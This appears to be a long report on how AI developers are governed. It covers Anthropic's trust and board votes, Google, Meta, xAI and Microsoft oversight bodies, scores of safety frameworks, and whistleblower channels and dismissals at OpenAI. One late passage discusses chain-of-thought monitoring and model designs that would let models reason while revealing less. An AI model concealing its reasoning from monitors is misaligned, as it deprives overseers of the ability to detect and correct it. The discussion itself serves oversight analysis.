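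These accounts are compatible if the seventh director formally belongs to the trust's class. The prospectus says that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, and "generally" allows for an exception. After reading the filing, thezvi reported that the Class T directors make up a majority but that one of their seats is "trickier". The condition is probably real, but it is less certain that the founders control the committee. Press accounts identify only one member, Daniela Amodei. If directors whom the trust alone elects hold most of the committee's other seats, the condition would not weaken the trust much.

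Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder can elect most of the board. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, the trust's voting power makes Anthropic a controlled company, and Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, a founder, on the nominating committee. That committee can veto part of the majority that the trust elects.

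Financial Express reports that most of Anthropic's directors are independent despite the exemption, and that only independent directors sit on its audit and executive pay committees.

### If the trust wanted to stop a release

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model. The trustees want three more months of testing, but the founders want to release it now. The trustees have no vote on releases, so they need four of the seven directors to agree with them. Suppose also that the three directors the trust elects on its own favor the delay, and the three the founders can elect oppose it.

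| Seventh director | Vote on the delay | If a release needs the board's approval | If managers can release without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the delay | 4 to 3 | Delayed | Delayed |
| Abstains, or the seat is empty | 3 to 3 | Delayed | Released |
| Opposes the delay | 3 to 4 | Released | Released |

A tied board vote stops a major release only if the company's rules require board approval, because the founders would then need a majority to launch. If managers may launch on their own authority, the trustees' allies need a majority to intervene. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected its board to make "the decisions of consequence", but directors do not gain a right to approve each model from that expectation alone.

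The trust and the committee can also block each other over the seventh seat. The committee can reject the trust's nominees but cannot install its own candidate, and if it rejects everyone, the seat stays empty and the board can tie. The trust cannot remove a seventh director who has come to side with the founders unless the committee agrees. Both sides therefore have reason to settle on a moderate, who may then decide the company's most important disputes.

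The trust has more freedom with its other three directors. If one of them opposed the delay, the trustees could elect someone else. But they cannot tell a director how to vote, because directors must use their own judgment in serving the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told La Nación that trustees who disagree with the board would have to replace directors, and that this power may not cover most of the seats. Finding a replacement can take weeks, and the model may already be on sale by then.

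### If the trust wanted a new chief executive

Replacing Dario Amodei would take the same four votes. He and his sister, Daniela, hold two of the three seats that the founders control, so the trust would again need the votes of all three of its own directors and the seventh director.

Even if he were dismissed, he would keep some power. He would stay on the board unless the Class F and Class A holders voted him off, and four founders could prevent that. He might also keep his vote in Founder LLC. The known reasons for expelling a founder do not include dismissal over a disagreement about risk, unless that counts as "cause". His successor could face three hostile directors and a founders' vote that decides every general stockholder matter.

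After Altman's dismissal in 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same thing could happen there. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told them it couldn't, according to Time. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, an Anthropic spokesperson said only that the trust itself could not dismiss employees. Directors could still vote to dismiss Amodei. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who talked with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a repeat.

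Hadfield's view seems more plausible than Israel's. The extra step makes a sudden dismissal less likely, because the trustees would first need directors willing to act. But the OpenAI directors had the votes in 2023 and still lost, because employees and Microsoft supported Altman. Nothing in Anthropic's share structure would stop its staff and business partners from supporting Amodei.

### What the trustees are entitled to know

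The trustees can use their power well only if they hear about problems in time. Their Class T share entitles them to advance notice of certain board actions that could significantly change the company or its business. The notice gives them a chance to object but does not give them a veto.

A separate agreement lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse, for example, to protect confidential customer information or when the effort required would be clearly unreasonable and plainly outweigh the benefit. On paper this is a strong right, since Anthropic would struggle to argue that sending a dangerous test result took too much effort. The exception for customer information could matter more, because evidence of how a model misbehaves after release often comes from customers' use of it.

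But the trustees, like the directors, have other jobs and must know what to ask for. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the trust also advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks, so trustees should learn of some problems without having to ask, if managers consult them early. *The Filing*, a post on the blog thesythesis.ai, says the trust also has a right to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, though a blog post is weak evidence for a legal right. Such a review could make up for the trustees' lack of technical expertise.

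In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dropped an earlier pledge to pause work on dangerous models regardless of what competitors had released. The trustees' view of the change is unconfirmed, as is whether or how individual directors voted on it. By Anthropic's count, directors chosen by the trust became a majority only in April, so in February they would have needed the support of at least one other director to block the change. Morley and colleagues do not mention any trustee vote on safety policy.

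On the day of the listing, Amodei made a promise that sounds stricter than the new policy. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes a message in which he said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe and under human control, and would not bend to business or political pressure. Yet thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that the only step Anthropic will take alone toward slowing down is admitting outside evaluators, because the rest has to happen across the industry. If the promise and the policy conflict, directors could hold Amodei to what he said, but no stockholder outside the founders' group could outvote him on it.

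### Protection from investors, and from founders

Anthropic's best argument for the structure is that investors cannot take over the company and drop its safeguards. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports the prospectus's warning that the arrangement could make an unwanted merger or takeover bid more difficult. Investors may see this as a drawback, but it also counters what Hart and Zingales call amoral drift, in which stockholders sell to a bidder who plans to cut safeguards.

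Gadinis illustrates the danger with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. In Gadinis's view, Musk offered so much money that the directors' duty to stockholders required them to sell, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation's directors may refuse such an offer. At Anthropic, they could also rely on the Class F share if the founders agreed.

Amazon and Google, Anthropic's biggest partners, each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the listing price, but their Class N shares have almost no votes. In an ordinary company, stakes that large would probably give them considerable influence over the board.

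Votes are only one source of pressure, though. Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of that, $69.8 billion was due within twelve months, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year if it kept earning $16.96 billion a quarter, as it did in the third. Many of these payments are due whether or not Anthropic uses the computers. It owes Amazon and Google more than $100 billion each, so they have a claim on the company that does not depend on their shares.

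Anthropic can afford to wait for now. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing and private sale brought in roughly another $105 billion. Together, these would cover the coming year's commitments more than three times over, not counting salaries and other costs. Amodei's claim that the listing made the company better able to resist pressure is therefore reasonable in the short run. Anthropic could survive a pause of a few months, though it would be expensive. If the pause lasted several years, the company would be paying for computers without the revenue it had expected from them.

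None of this protects the public from the founders. Together they own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the listing price, or about $20 billion each. They have pledged to give away 80%, which would leave each of them with around $4 billion in wealth tied to the share price. The trustees have no such stake, and their independence would matter most in a conflict with the founders. The Los Angeles Times calls the outcome of such a conflict one of the "murkier aspects" of the arrangement.

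The vote counts suggest that the structure is strong when the founders share the trust's concerns and much weaker when they don't. If the founders and the trustees both want caution, investors can hardly stop them. But if the founders want to move faster than the trustees think safe, the trustees need the support of a seventh director, whom they cannot appoint or remove alone.

The founders may also be able to change the trust itself. According to thezvi, they can overrule it if employees side with them. Employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how much of their stock they have pledged to charity, so those with the most votes have given up the most personal gain. That might make them more willing to accept a delay, although they may also want their donations to be worth as much as possible.

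The trust will gain influence as the founders leave, because the Class F and Class E shares eventually expire while the Class T share can continue. But the founders' control could last for decades, since it does not begin to end until five of the seven have left. Until then, the trustees' strongest independent power is to choose three directors who will ask difficult questions and vote against the founders if the answers are unsatisfactory.

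## What happens at developers without a mission-based overseer?

Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft have no equivalent of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's nonprofit. Their parent companies' boards answer to stockholders, and founders dominate the vote at all of them except Microsoft. These developers have tried substitutes, including contracts, outside councils and internal committees.

### DeepMind's attempts at independence

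DeepMind's founders wanted an overseer before they sold the company to Google in 2014. In the year before the sale, the two sides signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) DeepMind created, according to an unnamed source in *1843* magazine, whose account 9to5Google relayed. If that is right, DeepMind had a protection on paper that OpenAI's nonprofit lost in the 2025 restructuring.

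But nobody had built AGI, so the right gave the board no say over DeepMind's work in the meantime. Someone would also have had to decide when a system counted as AGI, and Google would have had a commercial reason to argue that it didn't. Outsiders could not tell who sat on the board, though all three of DeepMind's founders were rumored to.

DeepMind's managers later asked for more independence. Their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarized in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory.

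Timing probably weakened the position of DeepMind's managers. When they asked for a new legal form, Alphabet already owned the company and could refuse. Anthropic's founders wrote their trust into the company's charter while they still controlled it, so later investors had to accept it or not invest.

### The council that lasted nine days

Google tried an outside body in 2019. On March 26, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) announced eight members of an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. They included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former diplomat William Burns, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times that year to discuss difficult questions under Google's AI Principles, such as facial recognition and fairness.

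Thousands of employees signed an open letter demanding James's removal over her views on transgender people, gay people and immigrants, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti resigned from the council. Inquirer's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019) adds that including a drone company executive had revived concerns about military uses of AI. Google dissolved the council on April 4.

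The dispute over James explains why the council ended so quickly, but the council was also poorly designed to prevent a dangerous release. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, set out five choices that a company faces when it creates such a body:

- **Responsibilities.** The body might advise the directors, oversee releases, help assess risks, review how the company manages risk, interpret its ethical principles or receive whistleblowers' reports.
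- **Legal form.** It can be part of the company or a separate entity with a contract.
- **Members.** The company has to settle who appoints and removes them, what expertise they need, and how much time and pay they get.
- **Decision rules.** These cover majorities, quorums and who can call an urgent meeting, as well as whether the company must obey the result.
- **Resources.** The body needs money, information and sometimes outside experts.

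The table shows these choices for Google's council, DeepMind's original ethics board and Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed posts on Facebook and Instagram. The details of the Oversight Board are from 2023.

| Choice | DeepMind's ethics board | Google's 2019 council | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Control any AGI | Discuss questions under the AI Principles | Review decisions about posts |
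| Legal form | Contract signed before the sale | Advisory panel | Separate trust and company |
| Members | Undisclosed | Eight outsiders chosen by Google | 22 people; a formation committee chose the first |
| Decisions | Sole control, on paper | Advice, at four meetings a year | Majority votes that bind Meta |
| Resources | Undisclosed | None announced | $20 million a year, funded several years ahead |

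Schuett and colleagues blame the council's collapse partly on the choice of its first members, and recommend that someone with enough time and expertise make those appointments. A formation committee might have anticipated the employees' reaction, but the council would still have met only four times a year, too rarely to review models as they became ready, and Google would still have been free to ignore its advice.

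Advisers whom a company ignores can go public or resign. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Their resignations made the disagreement public but effectively ended the board.

DeepMind had hoped for independence but got a board of Google executives, which had a different weakness because it was internal. Insiders can find out more than outsiders because they know whom to ask. But Schuett and colleagues point out that management can disband an internal body whenever it likes, and that members who oppose a profitable project have little protection from reprisals. An external body is safer from pressure but depends on the information the company sends it. A contract could give outsiders both binding power and access to documents, but few companies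 are likely to agree to one, and a company that broke it would usually face only a claim for damages.

### Who approves Google's models now

Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google (2026). Two other internal bodies deal with safety. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, the Responsibility and Safety Council checks research and projects against the AI Principles. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, co-chair it. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, leads the AGI Safety Council.

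The AGI Futures Council brings together Google's senior managers and members of Alphabet's board. It advises the board and management on long-term opportunities and risks, according to Google's *2026负责任AI进展报告* (2026), a Chinese repost of the company's responsible AI report. This gives at least some Alphabet directors a regular way to hear about AI risks. However, the directors hear about these risks alongside the managers they are supposed to supervise, and the council does not approve releases.

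Google DeepMind's safety framework has also become less clear about who is responsible for what. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that version 2.0 named three councils with a role in governance, while version 3.0, published in September 2025, referred only to an "appropriate governance function". Google DeepMind added a governance section in version 3.1, in April 2026, but a generally favorable review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls it thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgment.

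### Founder control at Meta and xAI

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and holds most of the votes, so he can replace any director who resists him. Investors have submitted proposals for Meta to report on child safety and on risks from its AI, but stockholders have voted them down. If Zuckerberg opposes a proposal, it fails even when every other stockholder supports it. Directors can still learn from the votes how worried outside investors are, but they do not need those investors' support to keep their seats.

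Meta's Oversight Board shows that a founder-controlled company can limit its own power. Schuett and colleagues identify it as the only existing ethics board whose decisions bind the company. But it has no authority over model releases, and delaying a major AI model could cost Meta billions, while restoring a deleted post costs very little.

Meta relies on its own safety framework, which commits it to stop developing a model if safeguards fail, but only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Meta might therefore not stop over a dangerous ability that a rival's model already provides. This makes the argument that someone else will do it anyway part of company policy, even for dangers where a second model would add to the risk.

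Musk founded xAI as a public benefit corporation (PBC) in Nevada. The company had dropped that status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own public mission. Unlike OpenAI, xAI had no nonprofit or trust that could have blocked the change. Losing PBC status may have made little practical difference, because a PBC's duties are hard to enforce, but it removed the directors' clearest legal permission to put the public ahead of investors.

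SpaceX now owns xAI, so its directors have to divide their time between xAI's safety problems and the rocket and satellite businesses. Because of Musk's voting power, an employee who reports a danger may get a very quick response if he is convinced, but has no independent overseer to turn to if he isn't.

xAI weakened its safety framework between a draft in February 2025 and the final version in August. Stelling and colleagues found that it had dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards, and had changed a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" into a statement that it "may" do so. The final version also omitted specific thresholds for dangerous abilities that the draft had contained. In July, between the two versions, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft thresholds.

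xAI published no explanation for removing the thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did so because of Grok 4 or for another reason, such as deciding that they were badly chosen.

### Microsoft's committees

Microsoft has no controlling stockholder, so its investors could realistically replace the board. Its AETHER Committee advises the company's leaders on AI and invites engineers to join its working groups. The committee had about 20 members when Schuett and colleagues examined it.

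Microsoft also set up a Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI to approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models by either company. This was the joint safety board at the center of the disputed GPT-4 approvals. Its design avoided some of the Google council's faults, because it dealt with specific releases and its members had inside knowledge. The members also came from both companies, so neither chief executive controlled the whole board.

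But both companies wanted to sell products based on the same models, and the joint board could review only what they submitted. Microsoft's reported GPT-4 test in India suggests that a shared committee needs a way to detect launches that nobody has submitted to it.

Microsoft does better using ordinary corporate controls. In its framework, it assigns responsibility for risks to named senior roles and subjects the framework to independent internal audit, which OpenAI and Meta do not do in theirs. Stelling and colleagues caution that these audits may check only whether staff followed the procedure, not whether the safeguards work.

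### Scoring the published frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governance.

The governance criteria cover who makes decisions, who can challenge them, internal and external audit, board oversight, the company's risk culture, and what it tells outsiders. One researcher scored these criteria, and two others checked all the scores for consistency. A developer got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and up to 100% for a full and firm commitment, with less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will".

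The table shows the results for the six developers. The last column shows whether the board has a risk committee with defined powers.

| Developer | Mission-based overseer | Overall | Governance | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | 49% | 25% |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | 35% | 90% |
| Microsoft | No | 18% | 25% | 10% or less |
| xAI | No | 16% | 16% | 10% or less |
| Meta | No | 21% | 15% | 10% or less |
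| Google DeepMind | No | 20% | 12% | 10% or less |

In the study, Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 75% on reporting to senior managers and directors, because they describe written reports on a model's abilities and safeguards and specify who receives them. xAI scored 0%.

All these scores measure published commitments, so a company with careful engineers would score badly if its framework were vague, and a company could score well without keeping its promises. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its unconditional pause commitment.

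### Does the overseer make the difference?

The two developers with mission-based overseers average 42% on governance, compared with 17% for the other four. The gap is large, but with only six developers, those two would take the top two places by chance one time in fifteen even if structure had no effect.

Part of the gap also comes from how Stelling and colleagues measured governance. OpenAI earned credit for its Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic for its trust, so their structures raised their scores directly. Other points came from arrangements that any company could adopt, such as Anthropic's executive in charge of its safety policy and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 38% on governance, more than OpenAI, with a management committee on AI risk and annual external audits. However, SaferAI had helped write G42's framework,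 which unsurprisingly matched SaferAI's criteria.

A more basic problem is that the same people may have produced both the overseer and the framework. Founders who worry about catastrophic risk are more likely to set up a trust and to write a detailed safety policy. Anthropic's case fits this explanation fairly well. The policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed came out in May 2025, almost a year before the trust first filled a majority of the board's seats, so the trust could not have imposed it.

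Changes within a single company would be better evidence, because its founders and culture stay roughly the same. The available cases are not encouraging for overseers, since Anthropic weakened its pause commitment despite having a trust, and xAI and Google DeepMind weakened parts of their frameworks without one. But Anthropic published a long explanation, while Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the other two companies' changes. An overseer may do more to make a company explain its decisions than to change them, but three companies are far too few to establish this.

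### Accountability to stockholders and regulators

Defenders of ordinary boards can reply that stockholders hold the directors to account for returns, while regulators deal with harm to the public.

The first part of this reply is weak at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX because their founders control them. It is stronger at Microsoft, but investors there are likely to use their power mainly to protect their returns.

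Regulation does not give developers with ordinary boards an advantage either, since the same rules apply to OpenAI and Anthropic. California's SB 53, for instance, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. That is a small sum for any of these companies, and the rule can also reward vagueness, because a developer that commits to less has less to violate. Regulators also often need someone inside the company to notice a violation and report it.

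## How does an employee's safety concern reach the board?

An employee who sees a danger at an AI developer has four main ways to alert the board: telling a manager, going to the company's internal safety group, using an anonymous hotline, or contacting a director. In the first three cases, someone in management usually decides whether the directors hear about it. Contacting a director bypasses management but can put the employee's job at risk.

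### Four routes and their weak points

Most concerns go first to a manager. This is reasonable because the people building a model usually understand a problem best, but managers also have deadlines. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which members of Congress wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack. The employees said OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers relied on reporting by *The New York Times*. If the account is right, the warning reached people who could have acted on it, and they chose not to. It is unknown whether any director heard about it before the attack.

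An internal safety group, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, can assess technical evidence but is less suited to judging concerns that no test covers.

A hotline can hide the sender's name, though on a small team the details of a complaint may reveal who wrote it. Someone also has to read the message and decide where to send it.

Writing to a director works only if the employee knows which director to trust. The director may also ask the chief executive about the claim, and so expose the person who made it.

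Telling the company first seems to be risky in general. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that advises insiders, cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In 75% of successful cases in 2021, the whistleblower had gone to the company first. The same was true of 95% of the people in documented retaliation cases. If the two groups were comparable, telling the company first would make retaliation about six times as likely. They aren't strictly comparable, though, and a company can hardly punish someone who went to a regulator and whose name it never learned.

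The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers. That may be good advice for employees, but if all of them follow it, the board will hear about problems from the government instead of from its own staff.

### What the four companies promise

OpenAI published a three-page whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and replaced it with a 13-page version in January 2026. Anthropic has published a policy for one type of complaint. Google and Meta have public codes of conduct but keep their more detailed policies internal. The table draws on these documents and on the Future of Life Institute's survey *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), in which Google described its own system.

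| Company | Who receives a report | Does it reach the board? | Protection for the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Managers, or the Compliance team through an anonymous hotline | Compliance may pass it to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Ban on retaliation; freedom to tell government bodies |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer; the president, if the report is about that officer | The president is a director; no automatic referral confirmed | Ban on retaliation; anonymous channel |
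| Google | Compliance, legal or HR staff, an ethics officer or an outside party | Staff may report to a director or board committee | Ban on retaliation; deadlines for a reply |
| Meta | Managers, lawyers, compliance staff, internal auditors or an anonymous hotline | Not confirmed | Ban on retaliation |

In its policy, OpenAI (2026) treats safety concerns differently from misconduct. A report of fraud or harassment can lead to an investigation, with an update normally due within 30 days. For a safety concern, Compliance and relevant experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may then send the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the SSC, or they may stop there if they conclude that it involves a business or policy decision that the right people are already making. This process is much less useful to an employee who believes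 that well-informed leaders are making a bad decision than to one who has noticed something that leaders missed.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI developer and credits OpenAI with fully or partly adopting eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But AIWI found no right of appeal in the policy and no way for an employee to take a rejected concern straight to the SSC. OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that staff could report to a director or board committee, yet the 2026 policy doesn't list directors among the people to contact. The policy's lists are only examples, so it doesn't forbid staff from writing to a director, but an employee who is already nervous might want explicit permission.

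Anthropic's published policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. An employee who objected when Anthropic dropped its unconditional pause pledge in February 2026 would have had no breach to report, because the company had changed the rule. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes two other routes: an emergency alert system for harmful uses and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements.

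When AIWI reviewed Anthropic's policy in December 2025, the Responsible Scaling Officer was Jared Kaplan and the president was Daniela Amodei, both co-founders. Both knew the company and its safety policy very well, but an anonymous complaint about a decision the founders had made together would still have gone to one of them.

Google made the most specific promises in the survey. It said it would acknowledge a report within seven days, give an update within 30 and decide within 90. If it missed a deadline, the employee could go to more senior people or to a regulator. Outsiders cannot check these answers against the internal policies. In Google's case, the board is Alphabet's.

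Meta (2026) invites staff to report possible violations of the law, its code or its policies. Meta's *Corporate Governance Enhancements* (2025) adds that they can do so anonymously through a hotline called SpeakUp. An employee worried about a model that breaks no rule may be unsure whether either document applies.

An unproven allegation against Meta also bears on how far its promises can be trusted. In July 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to the company about a claim that it had fired two anonymous whistleblowers for cooperating with a Senate committee on child safety (Senator Grassley's office, *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks*, 2026). He invited Meta to dispute the claim. If the claim is true, Meta identified the employees even though their names were withheld from the public.

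A company policy that bans retaliation may also be hard to enforce. Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. AIWI points out that an internal policy usually creates no legal rights unless the company states it does.

### Equity, secrecy and the Right to Warn letter

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

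The agreements also affected current employees, because anyone who expected to leave one day knew that OpenAI might control a large part of their savings when they did. The agreements also made it harder for a new director to learn from former staff, who might otherwise have spoken freely because they no longer had a job to lose.

OpenAI backed down in 2024 after press coverage, and Kokotajlo kept his equity. The company later told the Future of Life Institute that it no longer used non-disparagement clauses, except where both sides had promised not to criticize each other. It still had confidentiality clauses that could limit public statements, but said they did not restrict reports inside the company or to regulators.

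In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements could penalize staff for raising concerns with federal agencies, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. They said the agreements also made staff give up their right to government rewards for useful tips.

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Whistleblower Network News' *Open letter from OpenAI employees highlights concerns around oversight and whistleblower protections* lists their main demands: anonymous channels that reach the board and regulators, a culture that welcomes criticism, and no punishment for staff who go public.

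According to OpenAI (2026), the company had already opened a hotline in April 2024. The signatories wanted their concerns to reach people outside management, which a hotline alone does not ensure.

Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. Details of a model's design could help a rival or a foreign government, and a full description of how a model got past its safeguards could help criminals. These are arguments against a general right to publish, but not against telling directors, who already have a duty to keep the company's secrets.

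OpenAI's current policy lets employees report concerns to Congress, regulators and law enforcement without telling the company. It does not generally protect employees who talk to journalists or nonprofits. Staff in the European Union may have more freedom, because EU law can protect public disclosure when, for example, the danger is imminent or earlier reports were not acted on.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

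Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. In a June 2024 podcast interview, he said he had written a memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. He said he shared the memo with colleagues and, after a security incident, with a couple of directors, and that the human resources department then formally warned him for taking it to the board.

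In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also said OpenAI had told him the memo was a major reason for dismissing him instead of warning him again. The company denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

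Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he shared a document with outsiders, but disagree about whether it was sensitive and whether sharing it was the real reason for his dismissal. The warning he described would be worrying even if the later dismissal was fair. A board that lets managers discipline people for writing to directors will probably get fewer letters, and may take that as a sign that employees have few concerns.

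### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's dismissal of three more safety researchers arose from a disagreement about how to monitor AI models. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. Reading it can reveal that a model is planning something it shouldn't. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a paper urging developers to preserve the ability to monitor models this way. Jasmine Wang was a co-author. By the summer of 2026, people at several companies were worried that new designs would let models reason for longer while writing down less.

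*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report published by Hindustan Times and based on both sides' accounts, describes a proposal by Balesni and others at OpenAI that asked companies to avoid such designs. Balesni says he discussed it with a director and a senior executive. He says OpenAI also gave him permission to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

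Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator examining the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help, and Korbak talked with him on OpenAI's internal Slack and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On September 1 the news site *The Information* reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff questioned several employees, asked Korbak, Balesni and Wang to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, on October 1, the company called the three into separate, simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

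Korbak, Balesni and Wang say OpenAI gave them no written explanation. Korbak says the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although communicating with METR was his job. Balesni says he heard that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the company to remove that access. She opened one sensitive message by mistake and says she reported it within minutes. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to *The Information*.

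OpenAI says that the three broke clear rules on sensitive information and that their safety views had nothing to do with their dismissals. Its research leaders wrote in an October 9 statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company told NPR that they had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told the *Journal* that Signal was not an approved tool, that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that it did not object to Wang's access itself. OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it says they mishandled.

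Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they posted on October 8, to the bodies that are supposed to oversee safety: the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and that nobody could tell where the limits were if conduct that was normal one month was grounds for dismissal the next. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside assessors, to preserve its ability to monitor models, and to write clear rules for working with outside safety groups. They also mentioned rumors that they had shared a board-level memo, and said OpenAI had never put that accusation to them.

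That same week, OpenAI's research leaders replied that they agreed with the recommendations. Whether the SSC ever replied is unconfirmed. The public answer to an appeal for oversight therefore came from management, which had made the decision.

OpenAI's account is plausible. Its policy lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct, and a company that suspects a leak about its newest model has good reason to investigate. Privacy is a normal reason to withhold the details of a dismissal. Wang was one of nearly 400 OpenAI employees who had signed a petition in July for slower AI development, so that opinion alone can hardly explain why the company chose these three.

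But the researchers' account is also plausible. Korbak and Balesni were authorized to have contact with outsiders, and Korbak says the rules for the Hugging Face inquiry were still being written while he worked on it. Two of the three had helped investigate one of the most embarrassing events in the company's history, and all three had opposed a change in model design that might be very profitable. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for doing so. This criticism is strong if OpenAI had authorized them to share the information in question, but that is disputed. Koch also leads AIWI, so his commentary and AIWI's reviews are not independent of each other.

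A third possibility is that the investigators made an honest mistake. Balesni later wrote that part of him hoped it had been "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

All of this is harder to settle without the missing messages, which might have proved either side right. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Frightened employees also tend to use them, much as Ilya Sutskever sent directors his 2023 memo in a self-deleting email.

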